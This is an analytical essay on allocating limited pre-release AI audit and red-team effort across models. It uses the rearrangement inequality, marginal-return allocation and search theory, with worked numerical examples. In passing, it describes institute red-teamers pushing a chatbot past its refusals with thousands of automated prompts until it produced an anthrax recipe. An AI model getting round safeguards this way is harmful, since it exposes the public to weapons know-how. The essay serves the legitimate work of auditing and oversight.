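# Allocating scarce audit and red-team effort across AI models: should the largest audits go to the highest stakes?

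## What is being rationed when AI models are audited before release?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, its safeguards or its developer's practices by people who did not build it. Much of the audit is usually red-teaming, in which testers, or programs they have written, act as adversaries and try to make the model fail. They might try to get instructions for a weapon out of a chatbot, or test how far a model can get in breaking into a company's network. Auditors would like to do this before release, so that the developer can fix the problems they find before anyone is harmed.

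There are more models than qualified people can examine thoroughly, so someone has to decide which models get a long audit and which get a short one. The obvious rule is to give the longest audits to the riskiest models. The rearrangement inequality, a theorem about sums of products, seems to justify this rule, but whether it applies to auditing depends on what auditors do with their time and how much an extra week accomplishes.

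### What auditors do

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of auditing in nine high-risk industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, distinguishes governance audits, security audits and model audits. In a governance audit, the auditors mostly read documents about how the company manages risk, who is responsible for what, and what happens in an emergency. In a security audit, they check whether an intruder could steal the model or the company's data. A model audit examines the model itself, and each successive method is more expensive. The cheapest are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can often score. Next is "black-box" adversarial testing, where testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. "Gray-box" and "white-box" testing give them a partial or full view of the model's internal workings. Testers may also build tools around a model to draw out everything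 it can do. Some audits also study people using the model, for example to find out whether it makes a dangerous task easier.

Even a benchmark takes more labour than it might seem. Somebody has to choose or write the questions, and for biological or nuclear threats this takes a specialist in those weapons. Engineers have to prepare the data and connect the test software to the model. Then somebody has to judge the results, decide whether more tests are needed, and write the report.

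The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, describes red-teaming at Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Four specialists there asked a chatbot in various ways how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back, and the testing protects people only if the problem is fixed.

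Auditors try to get past a model's safeguards, but they also want to know what the model could do without them, since a determined attacker may find a way round them. The British institute, for instance, has measured how models from Anthropic and OpenAI handle a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and the models were much faster. This sort of test requires a different version of the model from the one the public gets. In the United States, developers frequently supply government testers with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

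Developers also run tests like these on their own models, but an audit has to come from outside the company. Private evaluators and government institutes do this work, and both depend heavily on the company's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When developers do give assessors more access, they typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies pick, because government institutes also test models.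 But those institutes cannot insist on seeing a model either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's institute has no legal power to compel access and relies on the developers' goodwill.

Stein and colleagues would divide audit work by how sensitive it is. They want public bodies directly involved in tests that concern national security and require looking inside the model. A private market, under public oversight, could handle governance audits, most security audits and routine benchmarks. If governments follow that advice, public institutes will do the hardest and slowest work and most of the rationing.

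### What an audit uses up

Expert time is probably the scarcest resource. A red team for biological threats needs experts in both pathogens and machine learning, and they must be willing to work for the auditor's wages. At the British institute, staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, according to The Star.

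The next constraint is access, which extra staff cannot replace. The British researchers get early versions of models but no information about how the developers trained them. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs will still be unable to examine a model's internals after another month of testing.

Testing also takes computing power, both for attacks that use thousands of automated prompts and for long trials in which a model works through a task on its own. It requires secure premises too, because detailed results amount to a guide to misusing the model, and a later model trained on leaked test questions can score well without having the ability or safety being tested. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend security clearances for anyone doing gray- or white-box audits of highly capable models, and the American agreements provide for testing in classified environments.

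The last scarce resource is time before launch. The British institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026. Audit results can also go out of date as developers adjust the model and the software around it, and as users change what they do with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Some of the work therefore has to be repeated.

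A convenient single unit for all of this is the auditor-week, which is one week of one qualified auditor's work. Three people working for two weeks make six auditor-weeks, and so do two people working for three. It makes sense to count staff time because an institute can move it between models more freely than any other resource. More auditor-weeks may help very little, though, if the main constraint is a launch date or a developer's refusal to grant access.

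### How much capacity there is

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest public testing bodies in the world, with over 100 technical staff. By its own account, it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. Its director reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, about two years after its founding (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*).

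The American counterpart is much smaller. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, gives a higher figure of about $15 million for this year because it counts half of a two-year $10 million loan. It still puts British funding at almost six times the American level and British staff at more than three times. Since the British headcount is about 100, the American centre would have just over thirty people at most. None of its six teams was hiring at the end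 of September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

By May 2026 this small centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that no one outside had seen. That figure can't be compared directly with the British total of 30-odd, which counts models rather than evaluations, and neither figure shows how deep the testing went. Transformer offers a rough check on depth. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for three of their 2026 models (GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable) list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The American tests may have been shallower, or aimed more at measuring capabilities than at breaking safeguards. The American findings may also be classified and so never appear in public documents.

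It is hard for outsiders to find out how much effort went to each American model. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June, and the Associated Press describes a halt to its published research. The halt does not seem total, since NIST still lists news from the centre about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, along with draft guidance on how to run evaluations.

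Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction like the United States or the EU would need hundreds of full-time auditing staff. They based this on how many people public bodies employ in industries with comparable risks, such as nuclear safety and the life sciences, and scaled the numbers to the size of the AI industry. They also estimate that a demanding model or security audit may take up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. Both figures are rough, as they acknowledge, and the first assumes an American AI industry of $25 billion, its size in 2024.

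The British institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. If those count as three threats and each needs a dozen auditors, the upper end of the estimate, one model occupies 36 people. Three simultaneous audits would need 108, roughly the institute's whole technical staff, leaving nobody for research or for building the tests. The American centre has slightly too few people for even one such audit. Many tests need far fewer people, but an institute that audits one model in depth has to audit others less thoroughly or skip them.

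### How testers rank models today

The most ambitious official attempt to rank AI models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

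The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", not from the public launch, which may come later. These partners are selected organisations that get early access, including operators of critical infrastructure. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for mandatory licensing.

The agencies also had to design the voluntary framework that sets out the procedure for all this. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details. Ten weeks later the administration had still not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear in mid-October: which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework itself, and whether a developer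 that joins can still share its models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a great deal to the British institute, which depends on voluntary access to mostly American models. In the title, Conner also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, regardless of what the order says about licences.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects to how the ranking works. There is no public definition of a covered frontier model, and the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors and accepts that this would take time and money.

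The order is a coarse version of the rule that the riskiest models get the most attention. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold. Any closer look would then have to come from somewhere else, such as the unclassified evaluations at NIST's centre. The threshold also splits models into only two groups. It does not specify how much effort each covered model should get, and the 30-day limit is the same for all of them.

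Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

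Level 1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Level 2 uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's word, and they want it soon for the companies closest to the cutting edge. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Effort is again proportional to risk, measured by nearness to the frontier, but Brundage and colleagues rank companies, while the executive order ranks models. They rank companies because harm can come from a model that a company uses only internally, or from a stolen one, and tests of a released product would miss both.

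Stein and colleagues similarly expect more capable models to get more rigorous audits. Their example is models trained with a great deal of computing power, a popular but contested proxy for risk. So these three works share the idea that the biggest audits belong with the highest risk, but none tries to show that this prevents the most harm.

### Stakes, risk weights and three models

The word "risk" can refer to either a model's stakes or its risk weight. A model's stakes are the expected harm if nobody finds its flaws before release. If a model has a one in ten chance of causing $1 billion of damage, its stakes are $100 million. Nobody can observe the stakes directly, so a regulator estimates them with a risk weight, a score such as the amount of training compute or the result on a cyber benchmark. A risk weight needs to rank models in order of their stakes, because otherwise the regulator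 may send the best auditors to the wrong model.

An audit's detection rate is the share of the model's stakes that auditors can expect to find in time to prevent. Because this is a share of the harm, it can differ greatly from the share of flaws found. In one exercise with Grey Swan, the British institute identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, while it found dozens in its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic. These counts don't show which exercise prevented more harm, since one route to a working pathogen may outweigh any number of minor lapses.

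Multiply a model's stakes by its detection rate and you get the harm that the audit covers. Add this up over all models and you get the coverage of harm:

C = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Here s₁ stands for the stakes of the first model, d₁ for the detection rate of its audit, and so on through all n models. An institute that wants to prevent as much harm as possible should pick the allocation that maximizes C.

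Suppose a small institute has 12 auditor-weeks to spend before three models, A, B and C, are released. Their stakes are 100, 30 and 10, in any unit, since only the proportions matter. The institute has already divided its time into three audits of 6, 4 and 2 weeks. Sorted pairing gives the largest audit to the model with the highest risk weight, the next largest to the second, and so on. If the risk weights rank the models correctly, A gets 6 weeks, B gets 4 and C gets 2.

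Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that each auditor-week raises the detection rate by ten percentage points, whichever model it goes to. No one has measured such a rate for AI audits in general, and a real one is unlikely to be so regular.

| Model | Stakes | Audit (auditor-weeks) | Assumed detection rate | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 40% | 12 |
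| C | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 |
| Total | 140 | 12 | | 74 |

Sorted pairing covers 74 of the 140 units of harm at stake, and most of that 74 comes from model A. The same three audits, of 6, 4 and 2 weeks, could be assigned in five other ways. Could any of them cover more harm, and would the answer change if an auditor-week were worth more on one model than on another?

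## What does the rearrangement inequality prove?

None of the other five assignments covers more than 74, which can be checked by working out all six totals. The rearrangement inequality shows that, for any number of models, no assignment covers more than the one that gives the largest audits to the highest stakes. Its proof also shows how much each mistake in the pairing reduces the total.

The standard source is *Inequalities*, by G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya. They pictured a rod with weights hanging at fixed distances from one end, as Vince recounts in *A Rearrangement Inequality and the Permutahedron* (1990). The turning force about that end is greatest when the heaviest weights hang furthest from it and smallest when they hang closest to it.

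### The theorem and its proof

Take two lists of n numbers, each in increasing order: a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ and b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ. Pair every a with a different b, multiply the two numbers in each pair, and add up the products. If π is any way of reordering the b's, so that aᵢ goes with bπ(i), then

a₁bₙ + a₂bₙ₋₁ + … + aₙb₁ ≤ a₁bπ(1) + a₂bπ(2) + … + aₙbπ(n) ≤ a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The sum on the right pairs the largest a with the largest b, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, which gives the largest possible total. Reversing the order of the b's gives the sum on the left, which is the smallest possible. In auditing, the a's are the models' stakes, the b's are the detection rates of the available audits, and the sum is the coverage of harm.

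The proof needs only two models to get going. Let their stakes be s and s′, with s the larger, and let two audits have detection rates d and d′, with d the larger. Suppose the institute has them the wrong way round, so that the higher-stakes model gets the weaker audit. Coverage of the two models is then sd′ + s′d. If the institute swaps the audits, coverage becomes sd + s′d′, and the gain is

(sd + s′d′) − (sd′ + s′d) = (s − s′)(d − d′)

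Both brackets are positive, so the swap always helps. The gain is the gap in stakes multiplied by the gap in detection rates.

If any number of models are lined up in order of stakes and their audits are not in the same order, some model has a weaker audit than the lower-stakes model next to it. Swapping those two audits raises coverage and leaves one fewer pair in the wrong order. Repeating such swaps eventually puts the whole line in order, so sorted pairing covers at least as much as any starting assignment. The same argument in reverse shows that the opposite order is the worst.

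An institute with 30 models and 30 audits of different sizes can assign the audits in more than 10^32 ways. It can get from any assignment to the best one in at most 435 swaps, so it doesn't have to check them all.

If two models have equal stakes, the first bracket is zero, so it makes no difference which gets the longer audit. An unsorted pairing can equal the sorted total only through ties like this. Day (1972), in *Rearrangement Inequalities*, states that a pairing reaches the maximum if and only if the two lists are "similarly" ordered.

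### All six assignments

In the three-model example, audits of 6, 4 and 2 weeks have detection rates of 60, 40 and 20 per cent, whichever model gets them.

| Weeks on A, B, C | Covered on A | Covered on B | Covered on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 | 60 | 12 | 2 | 74 |
| 6, 2, 4 | 60 | 6 | 4 | 70 |
| 4, 6, 2 | 40 | 18 | 2 | 60 |
| 4, 2, 6 | 40 | 6 | 6 | 52 |
| 2, 6, 4 | 20 | 18 | 4 | 42 |
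| 2, 4, 6 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 38 |

Starting from the sorted assignment, swapping the audits of A and B lowers the total by (100 − 30) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 14, from 74 to 60. Swapping the audits of B and C instead lowers it by only (30 − 10) × (0.4 − 0.2) = 4. The audits differ by two weeks in both cases, but the second drop is smaller because B and C are much closer in stakes than A and B.

The "permutahedron" in Vince's title is a diagram of this. Each possible order is a point, and a line joins two points if they differ by a single swap of neighbours. For three models the diagram is a hexagon, with 74 at the top and 38 at the bottom. One path down goes through 60 and 52, the other goes through 70 and 42, and the number falls at every step on both.

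If the institute assigned the three audits at random, each model could expect a detection rate of 40 per cent, and average coverage would be 40 per cent of 140, or 56. Compared with random assignment, giving the largest audits to the highest stakes gains 18 units of coverage, and the reverse order loses 18.

The proof uses the order of the stakes but not their size. If the stakes were 32, 31 and 30, the best assignment would still be 6, 4 and 2 weeks, but swapping the audits of A and B would lose only 0.2 units. A regulator who can rank the models but can't put numbers on their stakes can therefore pick the best assignment without knowing how much better it is than the alternatives.

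### Increasing differences

So far the value of an audit has been a simple product, stakes times detection rate. The swapping argument works for many other ways of valuing an audit too. Write v(s, w) for the value of spending w auditor-weeks on a model with stakes s. Value has "increasing differences" if, for any s larger than s′ and any w larger than w′,

v(s, w) − v(s, w′) ≥ v(s′, w) − v(s′, w′)

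In words, moving from the shorter audit to the longer one is worth at least as much on the higher-stakes model as on the lower-stakes one. In the example, extending an audit from four weeks to six adds 20 units on A and 6 on B, so swapping the two audits loses 14 units.

If value has increasing differences, no swap of neighbours into the right order can lower the total, so the rest of the proof goes through unchanged. Vince proves the converse as well. If the property fails for two models next to each other in the ranking, then there is some set of audit sizes for which sorted pairing is not the best. (It may still be the best for the sizes an institute actually has.)

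Mathematicians and economists reached this condition separately. Lorentz (1953), in *An Inequality for Rearrangements*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for functions on an interval. For smooth functions, the main one is that the mixed second derivative, here ∂²v/∂s∂w, is never negative. Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Marriage*, used the same derivative to explain who marries whom. If a trait in one partner makes the matching trait in the other more productive, the traits are complements, and total output is highest when like marries like. If the traits can replace each other, they are substitutes, and total output is highest when people with unlike traits marry.

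Increasing differences is also called supermodularity. Yildiz (2024) explains in *Supermodularity*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that a function is supermodular if it has increasing differences between its variables and is also supermodular within each one. When each variable is a single number, as stakes and weeks are, the second requirement holds automatically and the two terms mean the same thing. Topkis's *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* gives general conditions under which the best choice rises as some parameter rises. For example, if an institute could buy auditor-weeks for each model separately at a constant price, then with increasing differences it would never need to buy fewer weeks for a higher-stakes model than for a lower-stakes one.

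#### Diminishing returns

Sorted pairing, which gives A the longest audit, can still be the best assignment when the last weeks of a long audit find less than the first weeks did. Suppose that two weeks find 40 per cent of the stakes on any model, four weeks find 60 per cent and six weeks find 70 per cent, so the final two weeks of the longest audit add only 10 percentage points. Sorted pairing covers 70 + 18 + 4 = 92 units. The next best assignment, which swaps the audits of B and C, covers 88, and the other four cover 85, 79, 67 and 65.

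Sorted pairing is still best because one of the models must get the extra 10 points, which are worth 10 units on A, 3 on B and 1 on C. If d(w) is the detection rate after w weeks, putting two audits in the right order gains (s − s′)(d(w) − d(w′)), which is never negative as long as a longer audit finds at least as much as a shorter one. How steeply the curve flattens doesn't affect which model should get which audit, though it matters a great deal for the separate decision of how long the audits should be.

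All this assumes that every model has the same detection curve. A table of Becker's, meant for two couples, shows what can go wrong otherwise. Translated to auditing, a long audit would cover 9 units of harm on model X and 8 on model Y, while a short one would cover 7 on X and 4 on Y. Either audit covers more harm on X, and the best single pairing is the long audit with X. But that leaves the short audit for Y, for a total of 9 + 4 = 13. Giving Y the long audit and X the short one covers 8 + 7 = 15. The longer audit adds 4 units on Y and only 2 on X, so the condition of increasing differences fails when X is ranked above Y.

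#### Cases in between

Some ways of valuing an audit have neither increasing nor decreasing differences. *Composite Sorting* (Boerma, Tsyvinski and colleagues, 2023) studies one such case, in which workers and jobs differ in level and the loss from a mismatch grows more and more slowly as the gap widens. For an audit example, suppose two models have equal stakes, but one needs four weeks for a complete audit and the other needs six. The institute has one audit of two weeks and one of four. If it sorts by need, giving the longer audit to the model that needs six weeks, both audits fall two weeks short. If it gives the longer audit to the model that needs four weeks, that audit is complete and the other falls four weeks short. When the loss grows with the square root of the shortfall, sorting loses about 2.8 units and the other assignment loses 2.

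With increasing differences, the ranking alone determines the best pairing. In the case Boerma and colleagues study, the best pairing also depends on how many workers and jobs there are at each level, so a regulator could not work it out just from a list of models ranked by risk. Boerma and colleagues call the general problem outside the two pure cases an important open question.

The best assignment also depends on what the institute values. Coverage of harm counts every unit equally. Sorted pairing would still be best if the institute gave extra weight to large amounts of covered harm, since Vince shows that it maximizes the sum of any increasing convex function of the products. An institute that cared more about evenness could instead maximize the sum of the logarithms of the harm covered, which would make doubling the coverage of C worth as much as doubling that of A. All six assignments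 in the table would then tie, because the three amounts covered multiply to 1,440 in every row. An even stronger preference for evenness would favour giving C the longest audit. The case for sorted pairing therefore rests partly on the value judgement that preventing a unit of harm is worth the same whichever model it comes from.

### Three procedures with one name

People call sorted pairing "greedy" because it takes the biggest available gain first. They also use the word for two other procedures, and a proof that one of the three is optimal does not show that the others are.

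Sorted pairing only determines which model gets which of the fixed audits. It leaves the size of each audit unchanged and requires no estimate of detection rates.

Marginal allocation divides a pool of separate auditor-weeks instead of assigning ready-made audits. The institute gives each week in turn to the model where it adds the most coverage, and each model's total becomes the size of its audit. With a constant 10 points per week, the first week would be worth 10 units on A, 3 on B and 1 on C, so A would get every week until there was nothing left in it to find, a very different result from a 6, 4, 2 split. Federgruen and Groenevelt, in *The Greedy Procedure for Resource Allocation Problems*, trace the basic optimality result to work by Gross in 1956. The procedure finds the best allocation if there is one overall budget, each model's coverage depends only on its own weeks, and each extra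 week on a model adds no more than the one before.

That last requirement matters because the procedure looks only one week ahead. If auditors spent the whole first week on a model setting up equipment and found nothing, the procedure might never get to the productive second week. The guarantee still holds with caps on groups of models if any two groups are either separate or one inside the other, but it can fail when groups partly overlap. For example, an institute might have one cap on the weeks it can spend with a given developer and another on the weeks its biologists can work, and some models would fall under both.

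*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a method similar to marginal allocation, except that the evaluator learns during testing. The evaluator tests AI agents over many scenarios and uses the results so far to decide how many trials to give each one. With 6 per cent of the full trial budget, the method found 86 per cent of what a perfectly informed evaluator could have found, and 3.5 times as much as an equal split of the same trials. This is good evidence that uneven effort can work better than an equal split, though scenarios are much easier to switch between than whole models. The method also relies on a score for how serious each failure would be. If the score is wrong, the evaluator may keep neglecting scenarios that matter, and a scenario that gets few trials is not necessarily safe.

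One-by-one selection decides which models to audit. The institute might have time for five audits of equal length and twenty models to choose from. *Optimization of submodular functions* describes a procedure that starts with an empty set and at each step adds the item with the largest marginal gain, given the items already chosen. The institute has to recalculate after every pick, because what it learns from one model may reduce what is left to learn from another. If most of B's stakes came from a weakness that A also had, B could drop below C once A was chosen, and a ranking drawn up at the start would miss this. The classic analysis is *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978). As the title suggests, the procedure approximates the best set but does not always find it.

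### Six conditions for using the theorem

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models' systemic risks. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) describes the difficulty as getting meaningful information about risk without overburdening providers. The rearrangement inequality can't help with that trade-off, because the amount of auditing is one of its inputs. It also applies only where models share a limited pool of auditors. If each provider evaluates its own model with its own staff, a longer evaluation of one model doesn't reduce the staff time available for another.

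For an institute that does share out a common pool, the theorem justifies sorted pairing if six conditions all hold. If any of them fails, sorted pairing may still be the best policy, but someone has to show that by other means.

1. Someone has already fixed the audit sizes. The theorem compares the six ways of handing out audits of 6, 4 and 2 weeks, and no others. It does not compare them with audits of 8, 3 and 1 weeks, which use the same 12 weeks and, at 10 points per week, would cover 90 units. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose look like ready-made sizes, and they would be if each level came with a standard amount of work. Even then, a regulator would have a menu and not a fixed stock. With enough staff it could give every company the same level.

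2. An auditor-week is equally productive on every model. Six weeks must find the same share of the stakes on A as on B or C. This is what allows a single column of detection rates to serve for all three models. The swapping argument can tolerate some variation, provided the longer audit still adds more coverage on the higher-stakes model. It can't tolerate a case like Becker's table.

3. The institute knows how the models rank by stakes. It needs the true order, and what it has is an order of risk weights. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers one way to improve them. It breaks cyberattacks into steps and models the risk with and without help from a language model, including effects on the number of attackers and of attempts. One of the proposed uses is to decide where risk assessment should go first. The results are still estimates, and the theorem applies to the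 stakes themselves. If the risk weights put A and B the wrong way round, an institute that follows them faithfully gets 60 units of coverage, not 74.

4. Harms add up without overlap. The formula for coverage leaves no room for an audit of A to protect the users of B. If the two models share a flaw, one discovery may allow both developers to fix it, and the value of auditing B then depends on what auditors have already done with A. The institute can no longer write the total as a sum with one separate term for each model.

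5. Any auditor can take any model, and all the models are present at once. The theorem compares every possible reordering, so every reordering has to be available. It isn't if the team with six weeks to spare consists of biologists and model A is dangerous mainly for its hacking. Nor is it if A arrives in November and the institute gave its longest audit to B in June. The best of the assignments that remain may be far from the sorted one, and in the second case the institute had to choose before it knew that A was coming.

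6. The stakes do not react to the allocation. In the proof, the swap changes the detection rates of two models and leaves s and s′ alone. Developers and attackers may respond, however. If attackers learn that C gets only two weeks, they may turn to C, and its stakes will no longer be 10. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) treats a similar problem, the assignment of a limited number of reviewers to different areas of AI use, as a Stackelberg security game. In such a game the defender commits to an allocation first and the attacker chooses a target in response. The defender then has to judge an allocation by the harm that remains after the attacker has moved, and for that it needs a model of how attackers choose. Learning one from limited data, such as logs of past attempts to get round safeguards, is still difficult.

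## How large should each audit be?

The first of the six conditions was that the audit sizes are already fixed. An institute is more likely to have some staff and a few weeks before launch, and it can divide the staff's time among the models however it likes.

To choose the sizes, the institute needs to know how quickly the detection rate rises as an audit gets longer. Suppose that each week of work finds about 22 per cent of the harm that earlier weeks missed, on any model. The detection rate after w weeks is then

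d(w) = 1 − e^(−0.25w)

This comes to 22 per cent after one week, 63 per cent after four and 95 per cent after twelve. The figure of 0.25 is invented for the example, but searches of all kinds commonly find less in later weeks than in earlier ones.

### Equal marginal returns

The marginal return on a model is the extra coverage of harm from one more auditor-week. Suppose the last week on one model covered 2 units of harm, and an extra week on another would cover 5. Moving the week gains 3 units. With diminishing returns, each such move narrows the gap, because less harm is left to find in the model that gains time and more in the model that loses it. The institute can't improve the allocation further once every model it audits has the same marginal return. A model gets no time if even the start of its audit would return less than that.

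In symbols, with d′ for the slope of the detection curve and λ for the common return,

sᵢd′(wᵢ) = λ for every model that gets an audit, and sᵢd′(0) ≤ λ for every model that doesn't.

For the curve above, the marginal return on a model is a quarter of its undetected harm, so the returns on two models are equal when their undetected harm is equal. Model A starts with 100 units and B with 30, so A gets all the time until it is down to 30, which takes 4 × ln(100/30), or about 4.8 weeks. A and B then share the remaining 7.2 weeks equally. A ends up with 8.4 weeks and B with 3.6, and each has 12.2 units of undetected harm left. C gets no time because it starts with only 10 units, which is below that level.

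| How the institute divides 12 weeks | Weeks on A, B, C | Harm covered (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal returns | 8.4, 3.6, 0 | 105.6 |
| In proportion to stakes | 8.6, 2.6, 0.9 | 104.4 |
| Sorted audits of fixed size | 6, 4, 2 | 100.6 |
| Everything on A | 12, 0, 0 | 95.0 |
| Equal shares | 4, 4, 4 | 88.5 |

Even when the first condition fails, the best division still gives the most time to the models with the highest stakes, as long as all the models share the same curve and it has diminishing returns. However, the best audit sizes are different from the ones the institute started with.

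Misplacing a half-week of audit time makes little difference near the best division, because the marginal returns there are similar across audits. Dividing the time in proportion to stakes therefore loses only 1.2 units. Equal shares lose 17 units, which is much more than small adjustments to a near-best division could gain.

On these numbers, C would get audit time only if the institute had more than 13.6 weeks to spend. Some people will object to releasing C with no audit. The institute could meet that objection by giving every model at least one week. The best division under that rule covers 104.5 units, about one less than before.

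The common return λ can also help an institute decide whether to hire. In the example it is about 3 units of harm per week, so a thirteenth auditor-week would be worth roughly that much, which the institute could compare with the cost.

The best audit sizes depend heavily on how fast the auditors work. The table below keeps the stakes and the 12 weeks fixed but varies the share of the remaining harm that auditors find each week.

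| Found per week, of what remains | Best division | Harm covered | Covered by 6, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12, 0, 0 | 69.9 | 56.8 |
| 22% | 8.4, 3.6, 0 | 105.6 | 100.6 |
| 39% | 6.3, 3.9, 1.7 | 127.4 | 127.3 |

Slow auditors should spend all their time on A, because even after 12 weeks there is more left to find there than on B. Fast auditors soon have little left to find on A and should move on. Audits of 6, 4 and 2 weeks are almost exactly right for them. An institute that planned for 22 per cent would lose about 4 units if the true figure were either higher or lower.

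### Handing out one week at a time

An institute that prefers to assign whole weeks can use marginal allocation, giving each one to the model where it adds the most. These are the gains from each successive week in the example:

| Week on the model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 22.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 2nd | 17.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 3rd | 13.4 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 4th | 10.4 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 5th | 8.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
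| 6th | 6.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 7th | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 8th | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 9th | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The first five weeks go to A. The sixth goes to B, since it adds 6.6 units there and would add only 6.3 at A, and the remaining weeks alternate between the two. After 12 weeks A has 8, B has 4 and C has none, for a total of 105.4 units. Allocating in whole weeks lowers the total by only about 0.1 units.

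Shi, Zhang and Qin explain why this works in *A Faster Algorithm for the Resource Allocation Problem with Convex Cost Functions*. The problem amounts to picking the 12 largest numbers from the table. Because the numbers fall down each column, the 12 largest can never include, for example, B's fourth week without its first three. They add that others, including Fox, later rediscovered Gross's 1956 procedure, and they mention allocating software-testing resources as one of its uses.

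Fox (1966), in *Discrete Optimization Via Marginal Analysis*, says such schemes generate "undominated" allocations, meaning that no other allocation does better for the same effort or less. This helps an institute that isn't sure how much time it will have. If the launch is brought forward and only nine weeks are available, the first nine steps (seven weeks on A and two on B) are already the best way to spend them. If extra staff become available, the institute continues from where it stopped.

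### Where the exponential curve comes from

The curve 1 − e^(−0.25w) comes from the hunt for submarines. Bernard Koopman described the US Navy's wartime work on search in a confidential report in 1946, then reworked it for publication in the 1950s as a series, *The Theory of Search*, which ended with Koopman (1957). The problem was how to divide limited search effort among regions of sea when the target is more likely to be in some than in others.

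*An Introduction to Search Theory* (Braga, 1974) derives the curve from a ship or aircraft that follows a random path through a region. Each extra mile of track sweeps the same area of water, but a growing share of it has already been searched. If B is the chance of having found the target so far, a small extra effort that would succeed with probability p on its own adds only (1 − B)p. These additions sum to a total chance of 1 − e^(−x), where x is the total area swept divided by the area of the region. A random searcher who sweeps an area equal to the region therefore has a 63 per cent chance of finding the target. A perfect navigator who sweeps the same area in parallel lanes with no overlap would be certain to find it. Braga expects real searches to fall between the two and generally uses the random formula, because even small navigation errors cause gaps and overlaps.

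Braga compares ways of dividing search time among four regions of equal size, which have chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of containing the target. Searching all four equally gives a 39 per cent chance of finding it, and searching only the most likely region gives 35 per cent. Dividing the time in proportion to the chances gives 44 per cent, and doing the same for only the three most likely regions gives 45 per cent. Dividing the time to equalise marginal returns would do slightly better, at about 45.6 per cent, and would also leave out the least likely region.

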